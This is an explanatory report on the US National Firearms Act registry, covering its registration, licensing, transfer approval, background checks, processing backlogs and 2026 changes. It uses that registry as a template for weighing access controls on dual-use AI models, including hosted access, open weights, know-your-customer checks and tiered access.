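# The US gun registry as a template for controlling access to dangerous AI capabilities

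## What registration and transfer approval mean, for guns and for AI models

The US Congress passed the National Firearms Act (NFA) in 1934 to tax and register machine guns, silencers, short-barreled guns and a few other kinds of weapon. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), an agency of the Justice Department, keeps the central list of these items, the National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record, usually called the registry. For most of the law's history, nobody could lawfully transfer a listed item to a new owner until the government had approved that transfer. According to *ATF issues guidance on National Firearms Act transfers* (2026), an ATF release carried by the radio station WBIW, the agency has not enforced registration for most of the listed items since October 9, 2026. The registry is therefore an example both of a working system and of one that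 its operator largely stopped enforcing.

AI companies and governments are working out who may use the most capable AI models, some of which can find flaws in software or help design biological experiments. Some companies ask customers for proof of identity, and others give access only to organizations they have vetted. Lawmakers have proposed registers of models and licenses for developers. These measures resemble older controls on dangerous goods, and the US has used several of them in its gun registry for more than ninety years.

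### What the gun law covers

In the NFA the word "firearm" has an odd, narrow meaning. It leaves out ordinary rifles, shotguns and handguns, and it takes in silencers, which cannot fire anything. The statute, as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code* (2023), covers these items:

| Item | What the law counts |
|---|---|
| Machine gun | A weapon that fires more than one shot automatically for a single function of the trigger, or that someone could readily restore to do so; also its frame or receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism) and parts meant solely for converting another gun |
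| Short-barreled rifle | A rifle with a barrel under 16 inches, or a weapon made from a rifle that has such a barrel or measures under 26 inches overall |
| Short-barreled shotgun | A shotgun with a barrel under 18 inches, or a weapon made from a shotgun that has such a barrel or measures under 26 inches overall |
| Silencer | A device that muffles the sound of a portable gun (also called a suppressor), including parts intended only for building one |
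| Destructive device | Bombs, grenades, mines, larger rockets and missiles, and most weapons with a bore wider than half an inch, apart from sporting shotguns |
| "Any other weapon" | Concealable devices that can fire a shot, smooth-bore pistols that take shotgun shells, and certain guns that combine rifle and shotgun barrels; ordinary pistols and revolvers do not count |

The last category includes guns disguised as umbrellas, canes or pens, examples that the gun-control group Everytown (2026) gave in a comment to ATF. The law also applies to more than purchases. "Making" a firearm includes altering one, so an owner who saws a shotgun barrel down to 14 inches is making an NFA item and needs approval first.

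Congress wrote the National Firearms Act after the gang violence of the Prohibition years, as the Oregon broadcaster OPB recounts in *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (2026). The Justice Department said in a 2025 court filing, quoted by Everytown, that the law singled out "particularly dangerous and easily concealable weapons" that criminals could readily use. The law's main tool was a $200 tax on each transfer. Congress set the tax at about the price of a machine gun at the time to discourage the trade, according to the Congressional Research Service in *The National Firearms Act and P.L. 119-21* (2025). The tax was still $200 in 2025 and fell to zero on January 1, 2026 for everything except machine guns and destructive devices, according to an ATF rule in the Federal Register (2026). ATF also still enforces registration everywhere for those two classes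 only.

### Four controls that people confuse

Registering an item, licensing a person, approving a transfer and checking a customer are separate acts, and a government can require any of them without the others.

Registration links an item to a person by recording the item's identification, the date of registration, and the name and address of the person entitled to possess it. The link depends on a serial number, which the maker must put on the item in a way that people cannot readily remove. Registration does not by itself require permission. For example, a manufacturer in the business of making silencers registers a new batch by notifying ATF that it has made them. Because the registry works only if owners come forward, the statute bars prosecutors from using a person's own application or registration as evidence of an earlier or simultaneous offense, unless the charge concerns false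 information.

A license is issued to a person and covers an activity for a period of time. Anyone in the business of making, importing or selling guns needs a federal license. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Firearms* (2025), applicants must be at least 21, have business premises, and submit a photograph and fingerprints. The license lasts three years, and ATF can revoke it for willful violations but rarely does. In fiscal year 2023, 132,383 licenses were active and ATF revoked 170. Businesses that deal in NFA items also pay a special occupational tax. Federal law doesn't require ordinary buyers to have a license, but some states do. EFSGV's *Firearm Licensing*, a guide from a gun-violence research group, compares the process to getting a driver's license.

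Each transfer approval covers one item passing from one named holder to one named recipient. The NFA's definition of "transfer" includes lending, leasing and giving away, although ATF's regulations exempt sending a gun to a qualified dealer for repair. Someone who already owns a registered silencer needs a new approval for the next one, and even a sale between two licensed, tax-paying dealers goes through ATF. Approval also registers the item to its new owner, which is probably why people so often treat registration and approval as one thing.

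A customer check requires the seller to find out something about the buyer before the sale. For ordinary guns, a licensed dealer sends the buyer's details to a federal system that looks for nine disqualifying conditions, including a serious criminal conviction and a dishonorable discharge from the military. The system returns "proceed", "denied" or "delayed". If a delayed check gets no final answer within three business days, the dealer may complete the sale where state law allows. The check leaves almost no central record, because the government must destroy the identifying records of approved buyers within 24 hours and Congress has barred ATF from consolidating dealers' sales records into a database of purchasers. A registry, by contrast, exists to keep such records.

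Registration and transfer approval can end while other controls remain. In October 2026, ATF stopped requiring both for silencers, but dealers still need licenses and must run background checks. That duty falls only on licensed dealers. Lickenbrock (2026) points out in the Everytown article *ATF Calls Failure to Enforce NFA "Liberty and Justice For All"* that a private seller can now transfer a silencer without a check in states that do not require one. Under transfer approval, these private sales also went through ATF. Officials therefore overstated the remaining rule when they told the Associated Press that buyers must pass a background check "in all cases" (Richer, 2026, *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*).

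Lawyers blur the terms too, sometimes to support an argument. A friend-of-the-court brief, *Brown v. ATF Amicus Missouri* (2026), describes the NFA's registration rules as a "shall-issue licensing regime", in which the authority must approve every applicant who meets fixed conditions. The label supports the brief's argument that courts should presume the rules lawful under the Second Amendment. Local law can also combine registration and licensing. In Washington, D.C., gun registration also serves as a license, according to the campaign group Giffords.

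### Weights, hosted access and dual-use capability

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a large file of numbers called weights. The developer sets these numbers through training, a long and expensive computation that adjusts them until the model's output is good. To run the model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, does calculations on them with the weights, and turns the result back into text. The file contains everything the model learned in training, so anyone with a copy and the software and hardware to run it can use the model without the developer.

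Most people who use AI models have hosted access, meaning that the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Because every request passes through machines that the provider controls, the provider can ask customers who they are, log what they do, refuse some requests, and close accounts. It can also withdraw the model from everyone within hours by no longer running it. But withdrawal cannot take back answers that users have already saved, or stop someone who has stolen the weights from running the model elsewhere.

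An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Deleting the original from the developer's website doesn't affect copies people already have, so recalling the model would require finding every copy. The copies run on other people's machines, where the developer can't see or refuse requests. Holders can also pass the model on or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on data of their choosing, and fine-tuning can remove the developer's safeguards.

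The difference matters most for dual-use capabilities, which serve both protection and attack. A model that finds a flaw in a web server helps the owner repair it and helps an intruder get in. Vaccines and biological weapons draw on much the same knowledge of viruses. A defender and an attacker may look identical when they ask for help, so attention shifts from the request to the person making it.

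In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, listed ways a government might control access to AI models in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They included a ban on wide distribution of weights, export controls, licenses for firms that receive weights, and limits on API use. Under what NTIA calls structured access, a regulator or developer decides who may run the model, fine-tune it, or build it into another product. Staged release widens access step by step as evidence about harm comes in. One commenter urged developers to try a controlled release first and to publish the weights only if no substantial harm appeared, which makes sense because publication cannot be reversed.

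NTIA also warned that restrictions would make it harder for outsiders to inspect models and would slow research, including safety research. It said they would achieve little if other countries with capable developers kept publishing models. The NFA has no close parallel to this last problem, because a foreign machine gun still has to be physically brought into the country.

The four gun controls all have AI counterparts. A government could register models, license the companies that build or hold them, or approve each customer of a given model. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, a term from banking, requires a provider to verify who a customer is, and sometimes what the customer intends, before serving them. Tiered access gives groups different capabilities depending on how thoroughly the provider has vetted them. A trusted partner is an organization cleared to use a restricted model before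 the public or instead of it. In software, "license" usually means the terms on which a developer lets others use its work, rather than permission from the state.

### Why compare them, and where the comparison may strain

Guns and AI models can both do serious harm, yet most people who want them have lawful reasons. *More than a Quarter Million Suppressor eForms Have Been Processed*, an article in the National Rifle Association magazine *America's 1st Freedom*, puts the number of registered silencers at well over 5 million. Banning silencers would punish their lawful owners for the conduct of a few, and selling them without controls would leave the authorities with no idea who has them. Registration with transfer approval is a middle course, and anyone worried about an AI model that can break into computers might reasonably want the same for it.

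A gun is a single object with a serial number, and the seller no longer has it after a sale, so the registry needs to change only one entry. A developer who sends someone a weights file still has the weights, and the recipient can quickly make a thousand identical copies, none with a serial number. With hosted access, the customer buys a service and never receives the weights. The provider can monitor how the customer uses the model from day to day, which a gun dealer can't do after a sale. Weights may therefore be harder to control than guns, and hosted models easier. The closest equivalent to a National Firearms Act (NFA) transfer is probably a developer giving its weights to one named company.

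### Six questions for any access scheme

The same six questions apply to a gun registry, a company's vetting program and a proposed AI law.

1. What does the rule cover? The NFA mostly draws lines that an inspector can check with a ruler, and ATF's regulations even say where on the gun to measure the barrel. An AI rule has to find some substitute. Size is the obvious one, but NTIA noted that people were producing sexual abuse imagery with models far smaller than the 10-billion-parameter threshold (parameters are, roughly, the count of weights) in the US definition of a dual-use model.

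2. How does anyone verify identity? NFA applicants send in photographs and fingerprints. An online account may rest on an email address and a payment card.

3. Who approves, and by what test? The authority may be a government office or the seller itself. It may apply a fixed list of disqualifications, as the gun system largely does, or judge whether an applicant's purpose is a good one, which leaves more room for both insight and favoritism.

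4. How long does it take? ATF received 810,099 applications in 2025 for silencers, short-barreled guns and "any other weapons", against 303,859 in 2016. Delay falls on lawful users, and a wait that a gun collector can tolerate might outlast a model's useful life.

5. What goes on record, and who acts on it? Record-keeping and enforcement can part company. The NFA's registration provisions are still on the books for silencers, but ATF has stopped enforcing them.

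6. What legal power supports the rule? Congress built the NFA on its power to tax, and in August 2026 a federal judge in Texas held that the rules for the untaxed items could not outlive the tax. A company needs no statute to turn a customer away, but its rules bind only its own customers and it can drop them when it likes. A government that tried to stop people from publishing weights would face a constitutional challenge: several commenters told NTIA that the First Amendment protects publication, as some courts have found for software code, though NTIA also cited a legal scholar who argues that no general right to distribute weights exists.

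## How one silencer transfer is checked and approved

Until October 2026, a buyer could not lawfully take a silencer home from a gun shop before ATF had approved a Form 4, the application to transfer a listed item to a new owner. ATF still applies the full procedure to machine guns and destructive devices, though a separate federal law bars most private transfers of machine guns. This section follows the steps for a silencer that a licensed shop sold to a private buyer in the summer of 2026.

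### Filing the application

ATF had the silencer on record before the buyer saw it. The manufacturer had registered it by sending ATF a notice on Form 2, then applied on Form 3 to transfer it to the shop. Form 3 covers tax-free transfers between licensed businesses that have paid the special occupational tax. The businesses give their license and tax stamp details instead of fingerprints and photographs. Once ATF approved the form, the registry listed the shop as the silencer's holder, so the shop was responsible for starting the next transfer.

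Under ATF's regulations, the seller files the Form 4 in duplicate and signs it under penalty of perjury. Nearly everyone now files electronically. ATF's *eForm 4* (2026), a guide for private sellers, instructs the seller to fill in the form from their own account and says the buyer needs an account too.

Much of the form describes the item. The seller gives the manufacturer's name and address, the model, the caliber, the serial number and any other marks, plus the barrel length if the item is a short-barreled gun. The maker must cut the serial number at least 0.003 inches deep, in characters at least a sixteenth of an inch high, and may not use the same number twice. If an item has no serial number, the applicant must get one from ATF and mark it on the item.

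The rest of the application identifies the buyer, who gives a name, home address and date of birth and attaches two fingerprint cards and a photograph. The photograph must be two inches square, taken within the past year, and show the full face with the head bare. A foreigner on a temporary visa must prove that they qualify for an exception to the federal ban on gun possession by such visitors. The application must also include a sworn statement when a licensed dealer sells a machine gun, a destructive device or a short-barreled gun to someone without a license, but not when the dealer sells a silencer.

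Before the application went to ATF, the buyer had to send a complete copy to a chief law enforcement officer (CLEO), who could be the local police chief, the county sheriff, the head of the state police, or a state or local prosecutor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas noted in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*, its August 2026 ruling against much of the system, that ATF asked the officer to get in touch only with information that might disqualify the applicant. The officer didn't have to reply, and ATF didn't wait for a response.

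### The background check

ATF's NFA Division, the office that processes applications, sends applicants' details in daily batches to the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) for the background check, according to ATF slides from 2024. Dealers consult the same system when they sell ordinary guns.

Fingerprints seem to matter less in this check than the effort of collecting them suggests. ATF advises buyers to give their Social Security number, which is optional, because it helps the FBI tell them apart from people with similar names. That advice makes sense only if the search starts from names and personal details. *ATF Moves to Cut Fingerprint Cards and Passport Photos From NFA Applications*, a post on the gun blog CAT Outdoors, reports from a 2026 ATF filing that the FBI asks to see the prints in about 1% of cases. In the rest, the cards aren't used to confirm the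 buyer's identity during the review. They may still help investigators later, and having to submit them may deter someone who planned to use a false name.

A check stays "open" when the FBI finds a record that might bar the buyer but can't tell whether it does. ATF gives the example of an arrest for domestic battery with no recorded outcome. The FBI tries to reach the arresting agency or the court, because a conviction could bar the buyer from having guns but a dropped charge would not. In mid-2024, about 86,000 NFA checks were in a delayed or "researching" status.

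In an ordinary gun sale, the dealer may usually go ahead if the background check is still open after three business days. Under the NFA, the silencer stays in the shop, and ATF takes no final action until the FBI has answered or has run out of ways to resolve the question. If the FBI can't resolve it, ATF has to decide without an answer. ATF must refuse a transfer that would break the law, but an arrest with no known outcome doesn't show that the transfer would break it.

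### What ATF tests, and what it leaves out

After the FBI responds, an ATF examiner checks the application and its supporting documents for errors. ATF also judges whether state and local law allow the buyer to have the silencer. In 2024 the agency announced that examiners could return an electronic Form 4 once for corrections. Applicants would have seven days to fix the form before ATF automatically disapproved it.

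The 2023 version of the form (ATF, 2023) lets the official approve the transfer, with conditions if necessary, or disapprove it and give reasons. When ATF approves, it cancels a tax stamp on the original and returns the form to the seller. The seller may give the buyer the silencer only after that, together with the approved form. The buyer must keep the form and show it to any ATF officer who asks. A buyer who takes the silencer before approval commits a crime that carries up to ten years in prison.

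ATF denies a properly completed application only if the transfer, or the buyer's receipt or possession of the silencer, would break the law. A buyer fails if they have a disqualifying conviction or live in a state that bans silencers. Buyers don't have to take training or show that they can handle a silencer safely. ATF doesn't ask whether they own a safe, and nobody inspects their home. ATF also doesn't look into what they plan to do with the silencer, so a person with a clean record who plans to misuse it would pass.

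In early 2026 some ATF staff nevertheless acted as though an applicant's reasons counted. Form 1, the application to make an item, has a box for the applicant's purpose. *ATF Reverses Course After Denying NFA Applications*, from the gun-rights news site AmmoLand, describes three cases. ATF examiners refused two applicants who wrote that they wanted to exercise their God-given rights, calling this reason "insufficient". A third applicant, who wanted to make a short-barreled rifle, wrote "for all lawful purposes, including justifiable homicide". ATF approved that application on January 25 and later voided the approval in what it called routine quality control.

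ATF later approved all three and, according to AmmoLand, acknowledged that it should never have denied them. AmmoLand describes the denials as discrimination against the applicants' views. Three cases reported by an outlet hostile to the agency can't show how common such refusals were. But however common they were, the NFA contains no list of acceptable purposes, so an examiner who refuses an application because of its wording is applying a test that Congress didn't write. By approving the applications, ATF returned to the narrow test.

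### Trusts, companies and police sign-off

A silencer registered to one person belongs to that person alone. When the owner dies, the executor may keep it during probate, the legal process of settling an estate, but must apply to transfer it before probate closes. If nobody transfers it during probate and the owner's husband keeps it, it isn't registered to him and he can't lawfully pass it on.

Many couples avoid the problem with a trust, a legal arrangement in which named people hold property for the benefit of others. If the trust is the registered holder, each qualifying member may possess the silencer independently. In a proposed rule, *Joint Registration for Spouses Under the National Firearms Act* (2026), ATF observed that the trusts spouses submit are generally substitutes for joint registration and have little to do with estate planning.

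Trusts also used to let applicants avoid police certification and background checks. ATF described this history in the Federal Register (2026) when it proposed to end police notification. Individual applicants once needed a chief law enforcement officer to certify having no information that they would use the item unlawfully or that possession would break state or local law. Some officers refused to sign because they feared lawsuits if someone misused the weapon, and others because they objected to private people having such weapons at all. Applicants looked for a more willing official or formed a trust or company, for which ATF required no certificate. ATF didn't run background checks on the people behind these entities either, so a person who could not legally own a gun could, at least in principle, gain access to a machine gun through a trust without an FBI check.

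The National Firearms Act Trade and Collectors Association asked ATF in 2009 to drop the police certificate. ATF first responded in 2013 by proposing to extend both the certificate and the background checks to the people who run trusts and companies. Its final rule, issued in January 2016, applied the same identification and background checks to these "responsible persons" as to individual buyers, but replaced the certificate with the notice to police described above. An officer who objected could still write to ATF but could no longer block an application by refusing to sign.

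Gun groups welcomed the change. The American Suppressor Association said that local police would lose their "de facto veto power", according to *ATF to End Police Notifications for Deadly NFA Weapons*, published by Smoking Gun, a site run by Everytown, which opposes looser rules. Both sides gave something up. People who used trusts could no longer avoid the FBI check, and ATF stopped asking local police whether they had any information that an applicant would misuse the weapon. That question was crude, though, since a refusal often reflected the officer's opinions or legal worries more than anything known about the applicant.

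A responsible person is anyone with the power to direct how the trust or company manages its NFA items and to receive, possess or transfer them on its behalf. Trustees, partners, company officers and owners can qualify, but a beneficiary who only stands to inherit usually does not. Each responsible person fills in a questionnaire (Form 23), attaches a photograph and two fingerprint cards, and sends a copy of the form to a chief law enforcement officer. Licensed dealers, makers and importers don't have to do this. A trust or company that had an application approved within the past 24 months can certify that its documents haven't changed instead of sending them again.

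Examiners read each trust document to see whether the trust is legitimate and whether every responsible person has sent a questionnaire. The errors ATF reports are mostly simple ones, such as misspelling the trust's name or submitting a questionnaire for a child. Some applicants create a trust in which one person is the founder, the trustee and the sole beneficiary, which isn't valid. The FBI has to respond on each responsible person's background check, so one open check holds up the whole group.

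### What changed in 2026

ATF issued one final rule on these checks in 2026. Its other planned changes to the identification steps appear to have remained proposals in early December.

The final rule, ATF's *Conforming Change for Approving a Making Application* (2026), appeared on May 6. ATF's regulations had required the agency to contact NICS before approving a transfer, but not before approving an application to make an item, such as a silencer built at home under Form 1. ATF already ran those checks, and it said on a web page titled *Align* that the rule put existing practice into the regulations.

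On the same day, ATF proposed to end police notification. It had announced revised forms without the police copy in October 2025, but the Form 1 that ATF (2025) revised that December still told applicants to notify the police. In the 2026 proposal, the agency argued that the notices do nothing. It wrote that in nearly ten years it had not learned of any chief law enforcement officer who ran an independent background check or filed an objection, and that the general feedback was that police throw the notices away. It estimated that ending them would save applicants about $11.4 million a year, most of which is the value of the 15 minutes each person spends copying the form. The statute doesn't mention police notification, so ATF can drop the requirement without Congress.

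Opponents are mainly concerned about the safety of local officers. *Removing CLEO Notification Under the National Firearms Act Public Comment Letter* (2026), from the Office of Senator Schiff, argues that the notices let police know when such weapons reach people in their area. Smoking Gun gave the example of officers serving a warrant. ATF's record of objections doesn't show whether officers use the notices this way, because an officer who checks a file before serving a warrant has no reason to write to ATF. But if departments discard the notices, officers have no file to check. ATF offered only general feedback as evidence and asked police chiefs to comment. The dispute depends on how often departments discard the notices, which nobody seems to have measured.

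Two days later, ATF proposed to let married couples register an item jointly. Both spouses would submit the questionnaire, pass a background check and prove they were married. They could then hand the item back and forth without a new application. ATF would not extend this to friends or siblings, because it feared that people would register items together just to avoid transfer approval. If one spouse later lost the right to have guns, the joint registration could remain, but that spouse could no longer possess the item. Comments on the police proposal closed on July 6 and on the spouse proposal on July 7.

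A third proposal that summer, ATF's *Fingerprint and Photograph Requirements for Firearms Applications*, would allow a copy of a photo ID in place of the passport-style photograph and cut the number of fingerprint cards required from individuals from two to one. These changes would probably affect the quality of the check very little, because the FBI rarely looks at the cards.

### Why almost everyone passes

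ATF's *Current Processing Times* (2026) includes totals for the year up to November 5:

| Form | Finalized | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 1 (make an item) | 227,560 | 197,603 | 86.8% |
| Form 3 (transfer between businesses) | 787,776 | 786,563 | 99.8% |
| Form 4 (transfer to a new owner) | 1,405,144 | 1,369,993 | 97.5% |

The remaining 2.5% of finalized Form 4s include applications that ATF disapproved or returned without action and those that applicants withdrew. Some applicants may have withdrawn after October 9, when ATF stopped enforcing the approval rule for silencers and several other items. The totals are a little rough. ATF warns of a margin of error, and a separate breakdown by type of item on the same page implies an approval rate of about 83% for Form 1.

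We would expect a high approval rate if the process scared off the people it was meant to stop. Someone who knows that a conviction bars them from having guns has little reason to send a federal agency their fingerprints, photograph and home address, and people who never apply aren't counted as refusals. The process also puts off lawful owners. Brady Wetz, a Texas gun enthusiast and a plaintiff in the Silencer Shop case, told the court that the registration requirements had deterred him from acquiring NFA items.

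Self-selection would produce the same figure. People who buy a silencer through a licensed shop and wait for permission are probably more law-abiding than average. Many also buy more than one, and a collector who passes five times adds five approvals to the total. ATF processes bundled applications separately.

The approval rate is equally consistent with weak screening. The FBI can find only what someone has recorded, and ATF doesn't test for anything else. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would need ATF's reasons for each refusal and some measure of how often approved owners go on to commit crimes with their items.

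Makers and buyers face the same legal test, yet applications to make an item fail about five times as often as Form 4 applications to transfer one. Paperwork mistakes are a likely cause, because makers usually file on their own, while a dealer who sells silencers may file Form 4s every week. ATF also approved only 604 of the 1,198 finalized applications to make "any other weapon", the category that includes pen guns. Many of those applicants probably misunderstood what the category covers, since it is unlikely that half of them had criminal records.

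## Waiting for approval: backlogs at the gun registry

Most silencer buyers could count on approval and mainly wanted to know when it would come. In early 2021, approval took about nine months. By October 2026, it took four or five days for someone filing electronically, even though ATF was handling far more applications.

### How the paperwork grew

ATF processed 41,937 NFA forms in fiscal year 2002, according to its *Firearms Commerce in the United States* (2021). The agency's *Data & Statistics* page gives 1,373,305 for fiscal 2024, about 33 times as many, and 1,507,443 for fiscal 2025. The yearly total passed 100,000 in 2011 and a million in 2023.

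Eger (2026), writing on the gun-sales site Guns.com, gives a different starting figure. He says ATF processed 311,892 forms in 2001, but that number counts firearms. A manufacturer can report a whole batch of silencers on one Form 2, so the 1.5 million forms of fiscal 2025 covered 5.8 million firearms. ATF's own labels made the two counts easy to confuse. The title of a chart in its 2021 report described forms as firearms, and ATF's *Firearms Commerce in the United States* (2024) corrected the title in a footnote.

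Silencers account for most of the growth. Eger cites a trade group's count of 83,627 registered silencers in 2000, and ATF counted 7,471,189 on November 16, 2026.

### From paper to electronic forms

The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, put the wait for a Form 4 at around 280 days in early 2021, according to *NFA Wait Times Continue to Drop* (2026) in the National Rifle Association magazine American Rifleman. A July 2026 press release from ATF (2026) gives a lower figure, an average of about 150 days for fiscal 2021. The trade association may have been describing the worst months, or paper forms sent in by individuals.

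Paper applications were a large part of the problem. ATF's *Enforcement Programs and Services Processing Times* (2020) shows that people could file Form 1 electronically by September 2020, with an average wait of 60 days, but lists the electronic Form 4 as "Not Yet Available". ATF had tried an electronic Form 4 in 2014 and 2015 but abandoned it because its database was too old. It announced a new version in 2021.

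Electronic filing didn't bring quick decisions at first. *Statement of Robert Cekada* (Cekada, 2026), the ATF director's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reports that electronic Form 4s still took an average of 230 days in 2023. By early 2024 the average was 53 days for electronic forms and 245 for paper ones.

In between, ATF had probably changed the order in which it processed applications. It used to take them roughly in order of arrival, month by month, even when some were still waiting on the FBI. In its 2024 slides, ATF called this "untenable", because an examiner can't finish a case until the FBI has answered. Under the new system, examiners take up only applications the FBI has answered. ATF said it was handling electronic Form 4s from individuals in real time as the FBI cleared them, and that examiners often ran out of these and moved on to trusts.

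### Estimating the wait from the size of the queue

A simple rule, known as Little's law, links the length of a queue to the time people spend in it:

average wait = cases pending ÷ cases finished per day

ATF's backlog fell from 317,370 pending applications at the end of fiscal 2022 to 261,606 a year later and 180,067 on June 3, 2024. ATF finished 1,373,305 forms in fiscal 2024, or about 3,760 a day. At that rate, the June backlog amounted to about 48 days of work, close to the 53 days that electronic applicants were waiting earlier that year.

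The rule is exact only when cases arrive about as fast as they leave. If the queue is shrinking, as it was in 2024, someone who joins it will probably wait less than the estimate. The estimate also depends on what ATF counts as pending. A web notice from ATF (2024), dated two days before the slides' figure, gives 198,309 pending applications, which would make the estimated wait 53 days.

A bigger weakness is that the calculation combines forms with very different processing times. A manufacturer's notice takes a day or two, while a trust's application may take weeks. In May 2026, ATF finished 216,669 applications, about 7,000 a day, and had 106,598 pending, so the rule gives a wait of about 15 days, but hardly anyone waited close to 15 days. Electronic Form 4s from individuals averaged 8 days, electronic Form 1s averaged 62, and transfers between businesses took one.

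### Why some applicants waited much longer

Of the 198,309 applications pending on June 1, 2024, the FBI was still researching 86,411, the "open" checks described earlier. The same rule gives a rough estimate of how long these people waited. If one application in ten got stuck, or about 376 a day, the average wait would be 86,411 divided by 376, or 230 days. The one-in-ten share is an assumption, and a smaller share would mean a longer wait, but the estimate shows how an average of 48 days can include a group of people who wait most of a year.

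The gap widened when ATF stopped handling applications in the order they arrived. ATF could then approve easy cases quickly, but thousands of later applicants could overtake someone whose check was still open. ATF's published averages leave out some of this because they cover only the applications it finished during the month. A case that has been open for a year doesn't affect the average until ATF closes it, and closing old cases can then raise the average sharply. ATF reported that paper Form 1s finished in November 2025 had taken 533 days on average, while electronic ones took 6. By the end of March 2026 the paper average was 45 days, so someone who applied on paper in November probably never faced a wait of a year and a half.

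Trusts also wait longer because they get extra review. In July 2026, individuals who filed Form 4 electronically waited 9 days on average and trusts waited 33, according to *Understanding ATF Form 4* (2026), a guide from FastBound, which sells record-keeping software to gun dealers.

Some delays aren't the applicant's fault. AmmoLand's *ATF Processes Record Number of NFA Forms In February* (2025) describes a recurring bug that stopped people with "Jr." or "III" after their names from filing electronically. The NFA Division couldn't fix it and had to wait for ATF's information technology staff. Wait times can also vary for no apparent reason. The Firearm Blog's *Silencer Saturday #442* describes three applications its writer submitted within ten minutes on June 10, 2026, for silencers of the same make, using the same trust and personal details. ATF approved two after 30 days and the third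 after 37, and the writer didn't know why.

### The shutdown of October 2025

When the federal government shut down in October 2025, ATF furloughed the examiners who process NFA applications, so buyers with pending applications had to wait. On October 17, Gun Owners of America, a gun-rights lobbying group, announced that the examiners would return the following Monday, while the shutdown continued (*ATF Recalls NFA Examiners to Work During Shutdown in Response to Pressure*, 2025). The group took credit for the decision and said that ATF expected to clear the backlog in seven to ten days.

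Clearing the backlog seems to have taken longer. In November ATF received 91,023 applications and processed 114,072, so it was still catching up. By the time it published the November figures, it had only 19,800 applications pending, and individual electronic Form 4s were taking about 10 days.

The damage was small compared with the 35-day furlough of 2018–19, when examiners came back to a queue that was already long. A House committee still asked for a report, due in April 2026, on how ATF processes forms during shutdowns, according to the agency's budget papers. In any system that requires approval for each transfer, a gap in the agency's funding stops lawful sales as well as unlawful ones.

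### January 1, 2026

ATF took electronic Forms 1 and 4 offline on December 26 to prepare for the end of the tax on most NFA items on New Year's Day. When it reopened them, it received about 150,000 applications in a day, compared with the usual 2,500, according to American Rifleman's *150,000 NFA Applications Filed On Day 1 After $0 Tax Stamp* (2026). The usual figure may be too low, since ATF received 1,445,407 applications in fiscal 2025, or nearly 4,000 a day. Even compared with that higher average, the first day brought about 38 times as many applications.

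Some of these people had decided to buy before that morning. Dealers had sold silencers on layaway during 2025 and held the Form 4s until the tax fell to $0, according to Pew Pew Tactical's *ATF Struggles With 150,000 e-Form Submissions on Day 1 of $0 Fee* (2026). Owners who wanted to make their own items filed Form 1s at the same time.

The system did not go down completely, but the trade association reported "intermittent" glitches and delays across the country. ATF warned that applicants might get an error when they entered their PIN to submit a form, and told them to keep trying. By January 10, applicants were reporting control numbers (the serial numbers the system gives to applications) above 1.3 million. Yet ATF had received only about 290,000 applications by January 22, according to AmmoLand's *300,000 NFA Applications in First 22 Days of 2026, 150K Approved* (2026). The system probably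 issued a new number for each attempt, including the failed ones.

ATF had approved about 150,000 of the 290,000 by then, or 6,800 a day. At that pace, the remaining 140,000 would take about three weeks.

Demand stayed high after the first rush. GunsAmerica's *Silencer Form 4s Exploded After the Tax Hit $0* (2026) obtained monthly figures through a public-records request. ATF received an average of 60,972 silencer Form 4s a month in 2025, 240,321 in January 2026 and 147,313 in February. Applications to make a silencer at home rose from fewer than 300 a month to 13,248 in January. FBI staff said their NFA checks had risen from 3,000 to 6,000 a day. Checks grew less than applications, which suggests many people were buying several silencers at once.

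### The wait through 2026

The table gives average waits in days for electronic forms. The figures for November 2025, May 2026 and October 2026 come directly from ATF. The March figures come from *ATF Form 4473* (2026), a page by the silencer retailer Silencer Central. The Firearm Blog reports the figures that ATF posted on July 1, and FastBound reports the July figures, which cover only Form 4.

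| Period | Form 1 | Form 4, individual | Form 4, trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| March 30, 2026 | 40 | 4 | 18 |
| May 2026 | 62 | 8 | 25 |
| Posted July 1, 2026 | 59 | 6 | 26 |
| July 2026 | – | 9 | 33 |
| October 2026 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The surge barely lengthened waits for individual buyers. Nearly all of the extra waiting fell on people who filed through trusts and people who wanted to make their own items. In May, a Form 1 mailed in on paper even took less time (33 days) than one filed electronically.

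### What cleared the queue

ATF deserves credit for the first part of the year. It finished about 2,200 Form 4s a day in November 2025 and about 5,100 a day from January through May 2026. What happened after that is less impressive than the October waits suggest. The daily rates below are worked out from ATF's running totals for the year on June 1 and November 5:

| Form and period | Received per day | Finished per day |
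|---|---|---|
| Form 1, January to May | 1,069 | 719 |
| Form 1, June to November 5 | 535 | 758 |
| Form 4, January to May | 5,427 | 5,065 |
| Form 4, June to November 5 | 3,873 | 4,079 |

ATF finished Form 1s only about 5% faster in the second period, and it finished fewer Form 4s. The queue shrank mainly because fewer people applied. Form 1 applications fell by half, as one would expect once the people waiting for tax-free registration had filed. Some of the drop may reflect the August court ruling and ATF's decision in October to stop enforcing registration for most items. Withdrawals in October would also have shortened the queue.

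The November totals come from the table headed "Processed Year-to-Date", which ATF dated November 5, 2026. The same page has a second, undated year-to-date table that breaks the totals down by type of item. At least one row of the second table is wrong, because it shows 59,379 approved Form 4s for short-barreled rifles but only 26,028 finished ones, and every approved application counts as finished.

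It is unclear how ATF more than doubled its Form 4 output in the winter. Extra staff seems unlikely, because the agency's funded positions fell from 5,136 in fiscal 2025 to 4,696 in fiscal 2026. The budget papers don't list NFA examiners separately, though, so ATF could have moved people onto the work. Budgeted overtime was the same in both years, equal to 40 full-time workers across the agency, but examiners may still have worked long hours. The American Suppressor Association, a silencer trade group, said after the 2018–19 shutdown that examiners were known for working nights, weekends and holidays.

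Simpler checks don't explain it either, because ATF's plans to relax the identification steps had not taken effect.

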